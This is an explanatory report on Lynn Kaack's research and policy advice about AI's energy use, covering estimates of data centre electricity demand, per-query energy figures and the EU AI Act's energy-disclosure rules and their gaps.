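# Lynn Kaack on AI's energy use and its disclosure under the EU AI Act

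## Who Lynn Kaack is and how she advises policymakers

Lynn Kaack works on computer science and public policy as an assistant professor at the Hertie School, a public-policy university in Berlin. She also co-founded and chairs Climate Change AI, an organisation that supports work involving both machine learning and climate action. Her research covers how AI can help cut greenhouse gas emissions and how governments should handle the emissions AI causes. Since 2021, she and several groups of co-authors have argued that the law should require companies to report the energy use and emissions of their AI.

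AI needs electricity for training, the computation that produces a model, and for inference, the computation the finished model performs each time somebody uses it.

Kaack and her co-authors want to change the AI Act more than any other law. The European Commission proposed this European Union regulation on artificial intelligence in April 2021. Under the Act, general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are those that can do many different tasks. High-risk AI systems are subject to stricter duties because of how they are used, for instance in hiring or in critical infrastructure. In *Towards a Sustainable and Competitive AI Economy*, a report Kaack co-wrote, Gupta, Hacker and colleagues (2026) object that the Act's environmental provisions cover only general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and deal mostly with training.

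### Career and research

Kaack earned a master's degree in machine learning and a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. She then worked at ETH Zürich as a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer, according to *Lynn Kaack*, a biography from the Berlin digital conference re:publica. An older biography, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Lynn H. Kaack*, also lists her as a member of the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. The Hertie School (2021) announced in May 2021 that she would join its faculty that August.

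The Hertie School gives her title inconsistently. Its *Lynn Kaack advises federal officials on AI and sustainability* (2026) has "Data Science and Public Policy" in the article and "Computer Science and Public Policy" in the note beneath it. The 2021 announcement also uses the computer science version, as does *Impact AI* by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, which introduces her as one of eleven council members for a project on measuring the social effects of AI.

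Kaack leads the AI and Climate Technology Policy Group at the Hertie School. Publications in Hertie School's *AI and climate technology policy* include a database of more than 200 million European buildings and a method for estimating bicycle traffic across a whole city from its counting stations. She therefore approaches AI's emissions as someone who builds machine-learning tools for climate policy and wants more of them in use.

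Her group also belongs to AI-EFFECT, an EU-funded project running until September 2027 that is setting up a facility for testing AI in the energy sector. The Hertie team studies which rules help or hinder energy companies that want to use AI, and how uncertainty about complying with the AI Act affects them. In Hertie School's *Shaping tomorrow’s energy system with AI* (2025), Kaack said she had been wondering about this question "for a long time". Her proposals on disclosure are in some tension with this work. New reporting duties for high-risk systems could fall on some of the energy companies whose use of AI she would like to see grow, because critical infrastructure is one of the Act's high-risk fields.

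Kaack also works outside the university, through Climate Change AI. In *The energy footprint of AI*, Kaack (2025) listed the organisation's activities: workshops at the main AI conferences, a four-million-dollar grants programme, summer schools, a newsletter, and policy advice at the UN climate conferences.

### The 2022 framework

In June 2022 Kaack published a paper in *Nature Climate Change* with Priya Donti and Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon, David Rolnick of McGill University, Felix Creutzig of the Mercator Research Institute on Global Commons and Climate Change, and George Kamiya of the International Energy Agency. Kaack and her co-authors sorted machine learning's effects on emissions into computing-related impacts, immediate application impacts and system-level impacts. Most of her later policy work builds on the paper.

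Computing-related impacts come from running AI and from making and discarding the hardware. When a social media company uses a model to screen comments for abuse, each comment takes very little electricity, but the company may run the model billions of times a day. Manufacturing the chips also causes emissions, as does developing the model, when engineers train many variants to find one that works.

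Immediate application impacts result from what AI is used for. An oil company can use machine learning to find and extract oil more cheaply, which may lead to more oil being burned. But a building manager who uses similar techniques to control heating and cooling saves energy.

System-level impacts arise when AI changes how people live or how a whole sector works. The standard example is self-driving cars, which may use less fuel per kilometre but still raise total emissions, because people travel more when car travel is easier. Economists call this a rebound effect. Self-driving cars could also entrench private cars and lorries as the normal means of transport, at the expense of rail and buses.

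Kaack and others often call the computing-related impacts "direct" and group the other two categories together as "indirect", or application-related.

The six authors expected larger effects to be more uncertain. Electricity for computing is the easiest effect to measure and probably the smallest, while changes to whole systems are the hardest to measure and possibly the largest. Kaack was more cautious in her own comment for Hertie School's *Assessing the impact of AI and ML on greenhouse gas emissions*, where she said that the impacts easiest to measure "are not necessarily those with the largest impacts".

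That ordering rests mainly on reasoning about mechanisms. In 2020 the world's data centres, networks and digital devices caused about 1.4% of global emissions, and AI accounted for only an unknown fraction of that. AI's applications, by contrast, reach into transport, farming and energy supply, where most emissions arise. But nobody had a reliable total for the applications' effect on emissions. The only overall figures came from companies that sell AI, and these were not peer reviewed and did not come with full disclosure of the methods. The paper also appeared some months before ChatGPT. By April 2025 Kaack had marked AI's share of computing emissions on her diagram as "uncertain and now larger". The three categories are still usable, but the ranking of their sizes is less certain than it seemed in 2022.

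The framework shows why Kaack wants companies to report more than energy use. If two AI systems use the same amount of electricity, but one is used to forecast wind power and the other to find oil, a report on energy use alone would show no difference between them.

Reporting on applications is much harder. To work out how the oil company's AI affected emissions, someone has to estimate how much oil the company would have found without it. Kaack and her co-authors accepted in 2022 that exact numbers would often be unattainable, and suggested reporting orders of magnitude or descriptions in words instead. They also warned that reporting has costs, and that regulators should first ask where sector-wide measurement would be enough. They thought climate reporting might be easier to introduce where governments already planned other reporting duties for AI, citing the EU's proposed rules as an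 example.

### Statements in her own name

Kaack's solo statements on disclosure are short, and most reached the public through interviews and press offices. The detailed proposals are all joint work.

Kaack's own most specific remarks are in the 2022 press release on the framework by MCC, the Mercator institute where Creutzig worked. She said that researchers would like to be able to assess how individual AI services, companies and political measures change emissions. If they could quantify this better, governments could introduce reporting obligations, decide what to fund and create incentives for helpful applications. In this account measurement comes before reporting obligations, whereas Climate Change AI's *CCAI’s comments on the EU’s proposed Harmonized Rules on AI* (2021) presents reporting requirements as a way to collect the missing data. Both are reasonable, but together they describe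 a circular problem, since companies need methods before they can report and researchers need reports before they can improve the methods. The problem is smaller for electricity, which companies can meter, than for the effects of applications.

Kaack told the news site ZEIT ONLINE, for an article of 13 July 2022, that not everyone needs to understand algorithms, but people should know where and for what purpose others use AI, and how that affects the climate. Her remarks, translated by the Hertie School, support transparency in general but do not commit her to any particular rule.

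Kaack told *Abendschau*, the Berlin evening news programme of the broadcaster rbb, that "AI technology is not good or bad for the climate per se", according to an undated Hertie School summary. She mentioned ChatGPT, so the interview took place after that program's release in November 2022. She said the areas of AI then producing the most carbon dioxide were those related to deep learning, the family of techniques behind ChatGPT. She cited the railway company Deutsche Bahn as a good example of AI use because it uses the technology to maintain its trains. She also wanted industry and AI experts to talk to each other while developing new technology, to prevent harm to the climate.

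In the context of the framework, the formula means that the answer depends on the application, so somebody has to find out what the applications are. Readers can easily mistake the formula for neutrality.

### Policy advice since 2021

Kaack wrote about AI and climate for policymakers before she moved to Berlin. In May 2021 the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, published *Künstliche Intelligenz und Klimawandel* (Kaack, Donti and colleagues, 2021), a German-language paper for a general policy audience. The paper gives about four pages to AI applications that protect the climate, and roughly one page each to applications that may harm it and to AI's own energy use. Those proportions would look odd today, but they fit the view that computing was the smaller part of AI's effect on the climate.

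Climate Change AI submitted a public comment to the Commission on its proposal for the AI Act, asking the EU to weigh climate effects when it classifies a system as high-risk and to add emissions to the reporting duties for such systems. The comment was a group effort, and Gupta and colleagues cite the 2021 appeal with Kaack as first author. Climate Change AI's summary of November 2021 carries a note that it represents its authors' views and not necessarily those of the organisation.

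That same month Kaack addressed governments beyond Europe. The Global Partnership on AI, a forum where governments and experts discuss how to develop the technology, had proposed a committee on climate and biodiversity in December 2020. The committee's first output was *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021), a set of recommendations for government action written after consulting a broad range of stakeholders. Kaack was one of four lead authors, with Peter Clutton-Brock, David Rolnick and Priya Donti.

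They mainly wanted to help useful projects move from research into practice, through open data, research funding, affordable computing and training for officials. To address AI's own emissions, they asked governments to set reporting requirements "where appropriate" for the whole life cycle of developing and using AI, and to include cloud computing in emissions reporting and carbon pricing. They wanted common methods for assessing impacts and funding for impartial outside assessors. They also advised governments not to fund applications that conflict with climate goals.

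One of their recommendations was that governments buy AI and computing services only from companies with a net-zero target that covers Scopes 1, 2 and 3, the standard accounting categories for corporate emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers those from its suppliers and the use of its products. Scope 3 matters a great deal for AI because the electricity behind a firm's AI normally falls there if the firm rents its computing from a cloud provider, so a target that covered only Scopes 1 and 2 would miss those emissions.

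The report contained its authors' personal opinions and did not bind the partnership or its member governments. The two experts who led the committee wrote in the foreword that it was not a delivery plan.

On 30 April 2025, Kaack spoke about AI's energy footprint to a more technical audience, at a workshop on greener networks and digital services. BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, held the workshop for outside experts. She is the only author named on the slides, so their conclusions are hers, although she took the framework and several diagrams from the joint 2022 paper. She also gave input in 2025 to a study by the German Environment Agency, but the study's conclusions are the agency's.

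Kaack took on her most formal advisory role so far in March 2025, when the German Environment Ministry convened a panel of five experts to advise the government on technical developments in AI and their environmental implications. The other members were the computer scientists Udit Gupta of Cornell Tech and Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina, and the AI ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe of the University of Bonn. They worked for about a year and presented their findings to the environment minister, Carsten Schneider. The Hertie School announced the result on 16 April 2026, noting coverage in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the policy briefing *Tagesspiegel Background*.

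All five panel members signed the report, so none of its recommendations is Kaack's alone. Her influence shows in how Gupta and colleagues use the three categories of the 2022 framework as the basis for assessing and regulating AI's environmental effects. Since Kaack and another panel member, Strubell, had helped write that framework, its use here is weaker support for it than adoption by an independent panel would be.

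The panel gave the ministry an economic argument as well as an environmental one. It said German industry mostly needs small, specialised models for tasks such as predicting machine failures or checking product quality. These models use less energy and hardware than large generative ones, so a policy favouring them would help both the climate and the country's many smaller manufacturers. The argument is convincing for such tasks but weaker for companies that need large generative models, and the panel concedes that there are significant uses for those.

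The ministry can act on only some of the advice by itself. Germany largely controls its own research funding and public purchasing, but only the EU can change the AI Act.

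## How much energy AI uses and why estimates differ

Kaack argues for disclosure because people outside the AI companies know little about those companies' electricity use. She explained the problem most fully in her April 2025 talk to European telecoms regulators, where she compared how much energy different uses of AI consume and showed a chart of estimates for the total.

### What Kaack told the telecoms regulators

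Early research on AI's energy use focused on training. Kaack told the regulators that inference may use more energy than training over time, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek may have used less energy than its rivals to train its language model. But the model is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer, and generating that extra text takes energy every time somebody uses the model. It was therefore unclear how its energy use during inference compared with that of other models.

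She also compared tasks. Generating something new takes more energy than a discriminative task such as marking an email as spam, where the model sorts or scores existing content. Images take more energy than text. A general-purpose model uses more energy on a discriminative task than a model built only for that task. Her numbers came from fairly small open models, so she presented them as a lower bound.

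The evidence on inference's share of AI energy use is mixed. George Kamiya, one of Kaack's co-authors on the 2022 framework, and Vlad Coroamă reviewed more than 100 publications on data centres. Their review, *Data Centre Energy Use* (2025), cites data from Meta and Google that put inference at 60–70% of the energy used for machine learning, and training at 20–40%. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget in which research and development took 64.5% and final training runs only 5.7%, which leaves at most about 30% for answering users. The OpenAI figures describe a computing budget rather than electricity use, and cover one year at one fast-growing company. Still, Kaack's "may" fits this evidence better than the German advisory panel's later statement that inference increasingly appears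 to dominate. In any case, a company that reported only its final training run would leave out most of its energy use.

Kaack concluded that large language models "have an energy problem" and have so far contributed little to climate action. The size of that problem depends on total energy use, which nobody has measured.

### How researchers estimate total demand

AI companies rarely publish how much electricity their models use, so researchers work it out from things they can count.

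Some estimates multiply the number of AI chips sold by the power each one draws and the hours it runs. De Vries used this method in 2023 and estimated that the chips Nvidia made that year would use 5.7 to 8.9 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, and that those made in 2027 would add another 85 to 134 TWh a year. Kamiya and Coroamă found that his estimate is too high in assuming that every chip runs at full capacity all the time, but too low in leaving out other manufacturers' chips and all those already in use.

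They also think that the International Energy Agency (IEA) misread the study in 2024. The agency apparently mistook the electricity use of one year's new chips for that of all AI chips, and so projected only 90 TWh for AI in 2026. Kaack's chart of total demand used both De Vries and the IEA's 2024 report as sources, so a misreading may explain part of the disagreement in the chart.

Other researchers estimate energy use from the capacity of data centres, which they work out from construction records, permits and satellite images. The weakness of this method is that the result depends on how much of that capacity is used. Boston Consulting Group put global capacity at 60 gigawatts in 2023. Data centres would use 526 TWh a year if they ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours. Gupta and colleagues, the advisory panel, mention that Dutch data centres operate at roughly a third of their nominal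 capacity. At that rate, global use would be about 175 TWh.

Energy use can also be estimated by multiplying the energy of one query by the number of queries, but outsiders seldom have good figures for either.

The most dependable way to estimate the electricity use of data centres as a whole, including their non-AI work, is to add up what operators and governments report. Kamiya and Coroamă collected electricity figures for 60 of the largest operators, filled the gaps with their own estimates and arrived at 300–380 TWh for 2023. Two separate checks, one from national and regional studies and one from the best global studies, gave similar central values. AI accounted for perhaps 30–50 TWh of the total. This method relies on disclosure more than any other, but while most of the large operators publish electricity use for the whole company, only a few give a separate figure for their data centres.

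### Why projections for 2030 run from 210 to nearly 8,000 TWh

Kamiya and Coroamă found that projections of data centre electricity use in 2030 range from 210 to nearly 8,000 TWh, a factor of almost 40. The advisory panel cites this range to argue that current data are too poor even for basic forecasting.

The range is a weaker argument than it looks, because neither end is still a serious forecast and the factor of 40 between them is due more to a bad method than to missing data. The upper end is the worst case in a 2015 paper by Andrae and Edler, who multiplied expected data traffic by an assumed amount of energy per unit of traffic. Traffic is a poor guide to electricity use, which depends much more on how much the servers compute. Andrae later cut the expected case for 2030 from 2,967 TWh to 974 TWh. The lower end, 210 TWh, is less than data centres used in 2023.

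The estimates for 2023 are a better argument for disclosure than the forecasts for 2030. Kamiya and Coroamă wrote after 2023 had ended, yet even the studies they rated highly ranged from 210 to 440 TWh. Reporting could close that gap, but it couldn't show how many people will use AI in 2030, or for what.

Their own projection for 2030 is 600–800 TWh if growth continues at its pace since 2018, and 1,100–1,400 TWh if AI raises growth to 20% a year. They expect AI to account for 200–400 TWh.

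The latest official figures fall between those two cases. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity, which implies growth of roughly 14% a year. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. The IEA's 2025 projection for total data centre use in 2030 was almost the same, at 945 TWh, according to the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*. In November 2026 the agency was still warning of a possible doubling by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

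These sources are not fully independent of each other. Kamiya and Coroamă both reviewed drafts of the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, which contains the new projection.

Some analysts projected that AI alone would use 700–900 TWh a year by 2030. Kamiya and Coroamă dismissed this mainly because of the cost, but that argument is now weaker. Using 100 TWh a year means drawing a constant 11.4 gigawatts, as much as 11.4 million Nvidia B200 chips at 1,000 watts each. At $30,000 a chip, that is more than $340 billion, so the high projections would require over $2 trillion of chips. This seemed unrealistic in March 2025. But the IEA puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by 75% in 2026, for a total of over $1.1 trillion in two years. Some of that pays for buildings and other equipment, but shortages of chips and grid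 connections, which the IEA cites, are now a better reason than cost to doubt the high projections.

### Energy per query

BLOOM, an open language model that more than 1,000 researchers helped to build, is one of the few models with public energy figures for both training and use. HIIG's *AI between climate change and climate protection* (2026) gives 433,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for training and 914 kWh for 230,768 queries. That works out to about 4 watt-hours per query. At that rate, answering about 109 million queries would take as much electricity as training did.

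BLOOM dates from 2022, so the figures now serve only to illustrate the method and to show how much depends on a model's popularity. ChatGPT reportedly handles 2.5 billion requests a day, so it would handle 109 million in about an hour.

Companies have since published much lower figures. Google reported 0.24 Wh for a Gemini prompt, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT (Adolf, 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*). The research group Epoch AI independently estimated about 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Ebert and colleagues cite an outside estimate of 18 Wh for GPT-5, a later model that can reason.

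| Model or service | Energy per query | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about 4 Wh | Average of 230,768 queries |
| Gemini | 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt, from Google |
| ChatGPT | 0.34 Wh | Average query, from Altman |
| GPT-4o | about 0.3 Wh | Typical query, estimated by Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | 18 Wh | Medium-length prompt of 1,000 tokens, estimated by outside researchers |

The Gemini and ChatGPT figures are similar but measure different things. Google's is a median, so half of text prompts use more energy, and the figure would stay the same if the most demanding tenth used a hundred times more. It also excludes images and video. Altman's is an average, which includes heavy queries, but he gave it in a blog post, whereas Google published its method. Ebert and colleagues object that companies releasing such figures have not published their total usage or described a representative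 prompt. Without that information, nobody can calculate a service's total energy use from its per-query figure. Per-query figures also leave out the energy used for training.

At 2.5 billion requests a day, 0.34 Wh per request comes to about 0.3 TWh a year, while 18 Wh per request comes to about 16 TWh, as much as one and a half million American homes use. The true figure for ChatGPT depends on how many requests go to reasoning models, which outsiders have to guess because only OpenAI knows.

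The energy per query depends on how busy the server is, so even a careful measurement can mislead. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token the chip has to read the whole model from memory. Adolf explains that a chip serving 32 people at once does this reading once for all of them, so each person's token takes less energy than if the chip served only one. The energy per token can vary tenfold for the same model on the same chip. This may partly explain why BLOOM, which had modest traffic, used so much energy per query. Companies' figures are therefore comparable only if the companies state the conditions of measurement.

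### Reasoning models

The panel's report cites the AI Energy Score, a project supported by the AI companies Hugging Face and Salesforce that compares how much electricity different models use for inference on set tasks. The project added reasoning models in December 2025 and found that they used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning. Some used 150 to 700 times as much as the models they were developed from.

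Ebert and colleagues attribute this partly to length, since the reasoning models produced 300 to 800 times as many tokens. The finding therefore largely reflects how much text these models generated in late 2025, and developers can change that amount. The comparison also measures only energy, so it does not account for cases where a reasoning model solves a problem that the other model gets wrong. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini, because they cannot run those models themselves and measure the energy used.

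The panel's use of the finding is not independent confirmation either. Philipp Hacker, a panel member, co-wrote Ebert and colleagues' paper, as did the two researchers who wrote the AI Energy Score analysis.

The average of 30 is best read as a figure for one point in time, because the IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, efficiency gains would offset a thirtyfold difference in about eighteen months if people kept asking for the same things. But the agency finds that reasoning, video generation and agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, are spreading. These uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

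### The case for small, specialised models

The panel's economic case for small, specialised models rests on a technical argument. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model needs less computing when its developer can define the task more narrowly, and that many tasks gain nothing from reasoning or general knowledge. For example, a model that detects faults on a production line does not need information about history. They add that almost all climate applications of AI use specialised models rather than generative ones.

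The point about narrow tasks agrees with the comparisons in Kaack's talk. The panel also makes the bolder claim that the next breakthrough may come from a different kind of AI. It cites a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers in which, by the panel's account, 76% thought scaling up current language models was unlikely to lead to significantly more powerful ones.

The survey was already a poor guide to AI progress when the panel published in April 2026. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in 2026 the IEA reported that AI's capabilities were improving quickly. The respondents may still have been right about scaling, since new training methods may have contributed as much as scale. But a government that took the survey as a sign that large language models were nearing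 their limits would have badly misjudged the following year.

Getting a given level of performance from a language model has become much cheaper in recent years. Cost also covers chips and profit margins, so it is not a direct measure of energy use, but it matters most to a small manufacturer. If a general-purpose model is nearly free to use and a specialised one requires data and an engineer, the firm may well choose the general-purpose model even though it uses more electricity. The panel holds that sustainability and competitiveness reinforce each other, but in this case they could conflict.

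Its claim about climate applications has held up better. HIIG says language models might help with environmental education and translation, but adds that such benefits are hard to assess. Its more concrete examples are all smaller models that control industrial cooling, monitor peatland or forecast transport demand. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the obstacles to wider use. But that estimate covers AI in general, so it isn't evidence that language models in particular are saving much energy yet.

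### Could AI's benefits repay its electricity use?

Near the start of her talk, Kaack quoted Sam Altman's argument that it would be "a massive win" if training powerful AI took 1% of the world's electricity and that AI then helped people find a way to carbon-free energy or better carbon capture.

According to Kaack's slides, the world used about 29,500 TWh of electricity in 2023, so 1% is about 295 TWh. That is more than twice what all low-income countries used together. It is also close to what Kamiya and Coroamă expect AI to use in 2030, although their figure covers inference as well as training.

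In her later slides, Kaack says that companies mostly use AI to develop and run tech services, and for marketing and finance, and that very few applications of language models help the climate. She says AI will reduce emissions only if sectors such as energy, transport and agriculture use it on a large scale. Many of the tools for this are not ready for the market, and the rest have to fit in with existing equipment and procedures.

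Altman and Kaack are partly talking about different things. Altman is betting on a discovery, which could come even if language models have done little for the climate so far. The bet is more reasonable than it was in April 2025 because AI has become more capable since. Kaack is concerned with deployment, where better models help less. Even an excellent new design for carbon capture, for example, would still need somebody to pay for it and build it. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using AI, and that fragmented data and concerns about privacy and security were also barriers.

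The applications that demonstrably save energy today run mostly on small models, which need little electricity, so Altman also cannot use their savings to justify the consumption of large ones. Economic growth due to AI may even offset the savings. The IEA estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, about as much as the 3% that AI applications might save.

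## What AI model providers must report and what Kaack wants added

Kaack's requests to EU lawmakers go back to the first draft of the AI Act. She wrote Climate Change AI's August 2021 comment on it with Priya Donti, Jesse Dunietz, Konstantin Klemmer and Nikola Milojevic-Dupont. According to Climate Change AI's summary, they asked for climate effects to count in the high-risk classification. They also wanted providers of high-risk systems to report emissions from computing and describe the emissions they expect the systems' applications to cause or prevent.

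The Act that came into force in August 2024 met little of this. Lawmakers chose the high-risk uses for their possible harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, without considering emissions. Nobody has to describe how an AI application affects emissions. The Act partly met the five authors' request on computing. Providers of general-purpose models, a category missing from the 2021 draft, must document energy use, while providers of high-risk systems have a weaker duty. The Act also covers energy rather than emissions. A kilowatt-hour causes far more carbon dioxide on a grid that burns coal, so a regulator would also need to know where the computing took place to estimate emissions.

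The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a version closer to the comment. High-risk systems would have had to log their energy use, and organisations using them would have had to assess foreseeable harm to the environment. Both duties were dropped in negotiations with national governments. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector AI policy, later said that AI's effect on energy consumption had come up in those talks but "it was hardly possible to measure it", as Euronews (2024) reported. Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for caution about computing than about applications, because measuring the energy used for computing mainly requires companies to agree on what to count.

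### What the Act requires

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. The provider gives the documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

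Article 11 and Annex IV require providers of high-risk systems to document the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate them. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must record the computing used to build the software, but not the electricity used each time an employer runs it.

Article 40 requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for technical standards on reducing the energy use of high-risk systems and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. The Commission sent a request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final, which SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, attributes to haste. According to Bundesnetzagentur, the standards bodies have not yet delivered them, so there are no detailed requirements for documenting energy efficiency. Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work on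 AI standards in general. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request for more openness in late November.

Article 95 encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct on environmental impact, with clear objectives and indicators. Article 112 gives the Commission until August 2028 to review progress on the energy standards for general-purpose models and to consider whether binding measures are needed.

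The documentation duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. Three weeks after that date, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the AI Office asks for an energy figure, a provider without one now risks a fine.

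### Does the Code of Practice cover inference?

Providers can show that they comply with Article 53 by signing the Code of Practice and filling in its Model Documentation Form. Sources differ on what the form requires about inference. Kaack's slide of 30 April 2025 lists "inference energy reporting" for proprietary models as part of the Code. The Green Software Foundation, which promotes software with lower emissions, also says the form covers energy consumption during inference. But a year after Kaack's slide, Gupta and colleagues, the advisory panel that included Kaack, wrote that the rules yield only indirect data on inference, in the form of a count of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

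The panel is right about the final Code. The form has a section on energy use during training and inference, but providers report only the training figure in units of energy. For inference, they report how much computation the model needs for a task that they choose and describe. According to a note in the form, this is because energy use during inference also depends on things other than the model, and the form covers only the part that the model determines. Kaack gave her talk more than two months before the final Code came out in July 2025. Her slide may reflect a draft that required more, or it may be shorthand for the section's title, which would also explain the foundation's version.

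The difference matters because the same amount of computation can take very different amounts of energy. Answering a query might take 100 trillion operations on a chip that draws 700 watts and can perform 1,000 trillion a second. At full speed, the chip needs a tenth of a second and about 0.02 watt-hours. If it spends most of its time waiting for data and reaches only a tenth of that speed, it needs one second and, at the same power, about 0.2 watt-hours. The provider would enter the same number in the form in both cases.

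The drafters had a point, but a standard test could set the operating conditions, or the provider could state them. The Code requires neither for energy, and Gupta and colleagues object that it also lets each provider choose how to calculate training energy and inference computation. Two providers could therefore fill in the form correctly and still report figures that can't be compared.

The Commission's power to ask for more depends partly on how the phrase "energy consumption of the model" in Annex XI is interpreted. In *AI, Climate, and Transparency* (2025), which the panel's report draws on, panel member Philipp Hacker and his co-authors Alder, Ebert and Herbrich identified inference, application effects and the lack of a standard method as gaps in the Act. They also proposed an interpretation that would bring inference back within its scope. The form's inference item suggests that the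 Code's drafters read the Act in a similar way. Under that interpretation, the Commission could require providers to report measured inference energy without waiting for Parliament and the national governments to amend the law.

### The exemption for missing data

The form also lets a model provider enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate it because a computing or hardware provider has withheld critical information. The model provider then says what kind of information it lacks. This could apply to a company that trains its model on rented servers.

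In July 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislature, called on the Commission to close this gap (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission told him that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. He then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Lagodinsky argued that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

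His legal argument is stronger. When energy data is missing, the Act lets the provider work from computing resources, which Annex XI requires it to document anyway. Chip makers publish the power their products draw. An estimate from these figures would be rough, since the provider may not know how much electricity the building used for cooling, but the Act accepts estimates. It is hard to see when a provider could truthfully say that no estimate was possible.

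The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy reporting and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* says Anjinho also wanted to know how the Commission would decide on that suggestion.

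The European Ombudswoman closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, so closing the inquiry did not by itself remove the exemption.

The Act had been revised by then, but those objectives remained. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act, mainly by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, and the Council gave the changes final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Kaack and her co-authors are asking for new reporting duties while lawmakers have been loosening the Act.

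### What the panel wants added

Gupta and colleagues propose several changes for AI models and their users, but they name a legal instrument for only some. The legal routes this table gives for the others follow from how EU law divides powers.

| Proposal | Who would act | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Measured inference energy on standard tasks | The Commission, with standards bodies | Delegated act under Article 53 |
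| Energy figures for companies that build on a model | The Commission | Delegated act changing Annex XII, which lists what these companies receive |
| Energy figures for the public | Parliament and Council | Amendment to the AI Act |
| Independent audits | Parliament and Council | Amendment to the AI Act, or a voluntary version in the Code |
| Description of application effects | Parliament and Council | Amendment to Article 26 |
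| Environmental criteria in public purchasing | EU and national governments | Procurement rules and tender conditions |
| Right to an energy-efficient model | Parliament and Council | New legislation |

A delegated act is the quickest of the binding routes. The Commission writes it to fill in technical details of an existing law, and Parliament or the Council can block it but not amend it. Article 53 expressly allows the Commission to use delegated acts to set methods for measuring and calculating energy use.

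In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation for a study on measuring AI's energy use and emissions, which ran until 15 May. The study is also meant to support a possible energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reported that the questions covered inference and hardware as well as training. That scope is wider than the Code's and suggests that the Commission takes the problem of inference seriously, but neither the study nor the consultation requires anyone to measure energy use or emissions.

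The panel wants providers to measure energy use on standardised queries or benchmarks, and standards bodies to revise the requirements regularly as AI changes. Revision would be important because a test based on short chatbot answers would be a poor guide to the energy used by an agent that works on a task for hours. Even a good test would not show how many tasks a model performs, which may be the figure companies least want to disclose.

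### Trade secrets, audits and voluntary disclosure

The AI Office and national authorities can obtain the energy figures, but researchers, the public and companies that build products on a model have no right to them. The panel gives three reasons for transparency: helping buyers decide whether to use AI at all, helping users choose between models, and giving governments a factual basis for forecasting and regulation. Confidential reporting could serve the third. The AI Office could collect figures from all large providers and publish only the total, which would improve forecasts without revealing any one company's figures. But a firm needs separate figures for each model if it is choosing between two or has to report its suppliers' emissions under Scope 3.

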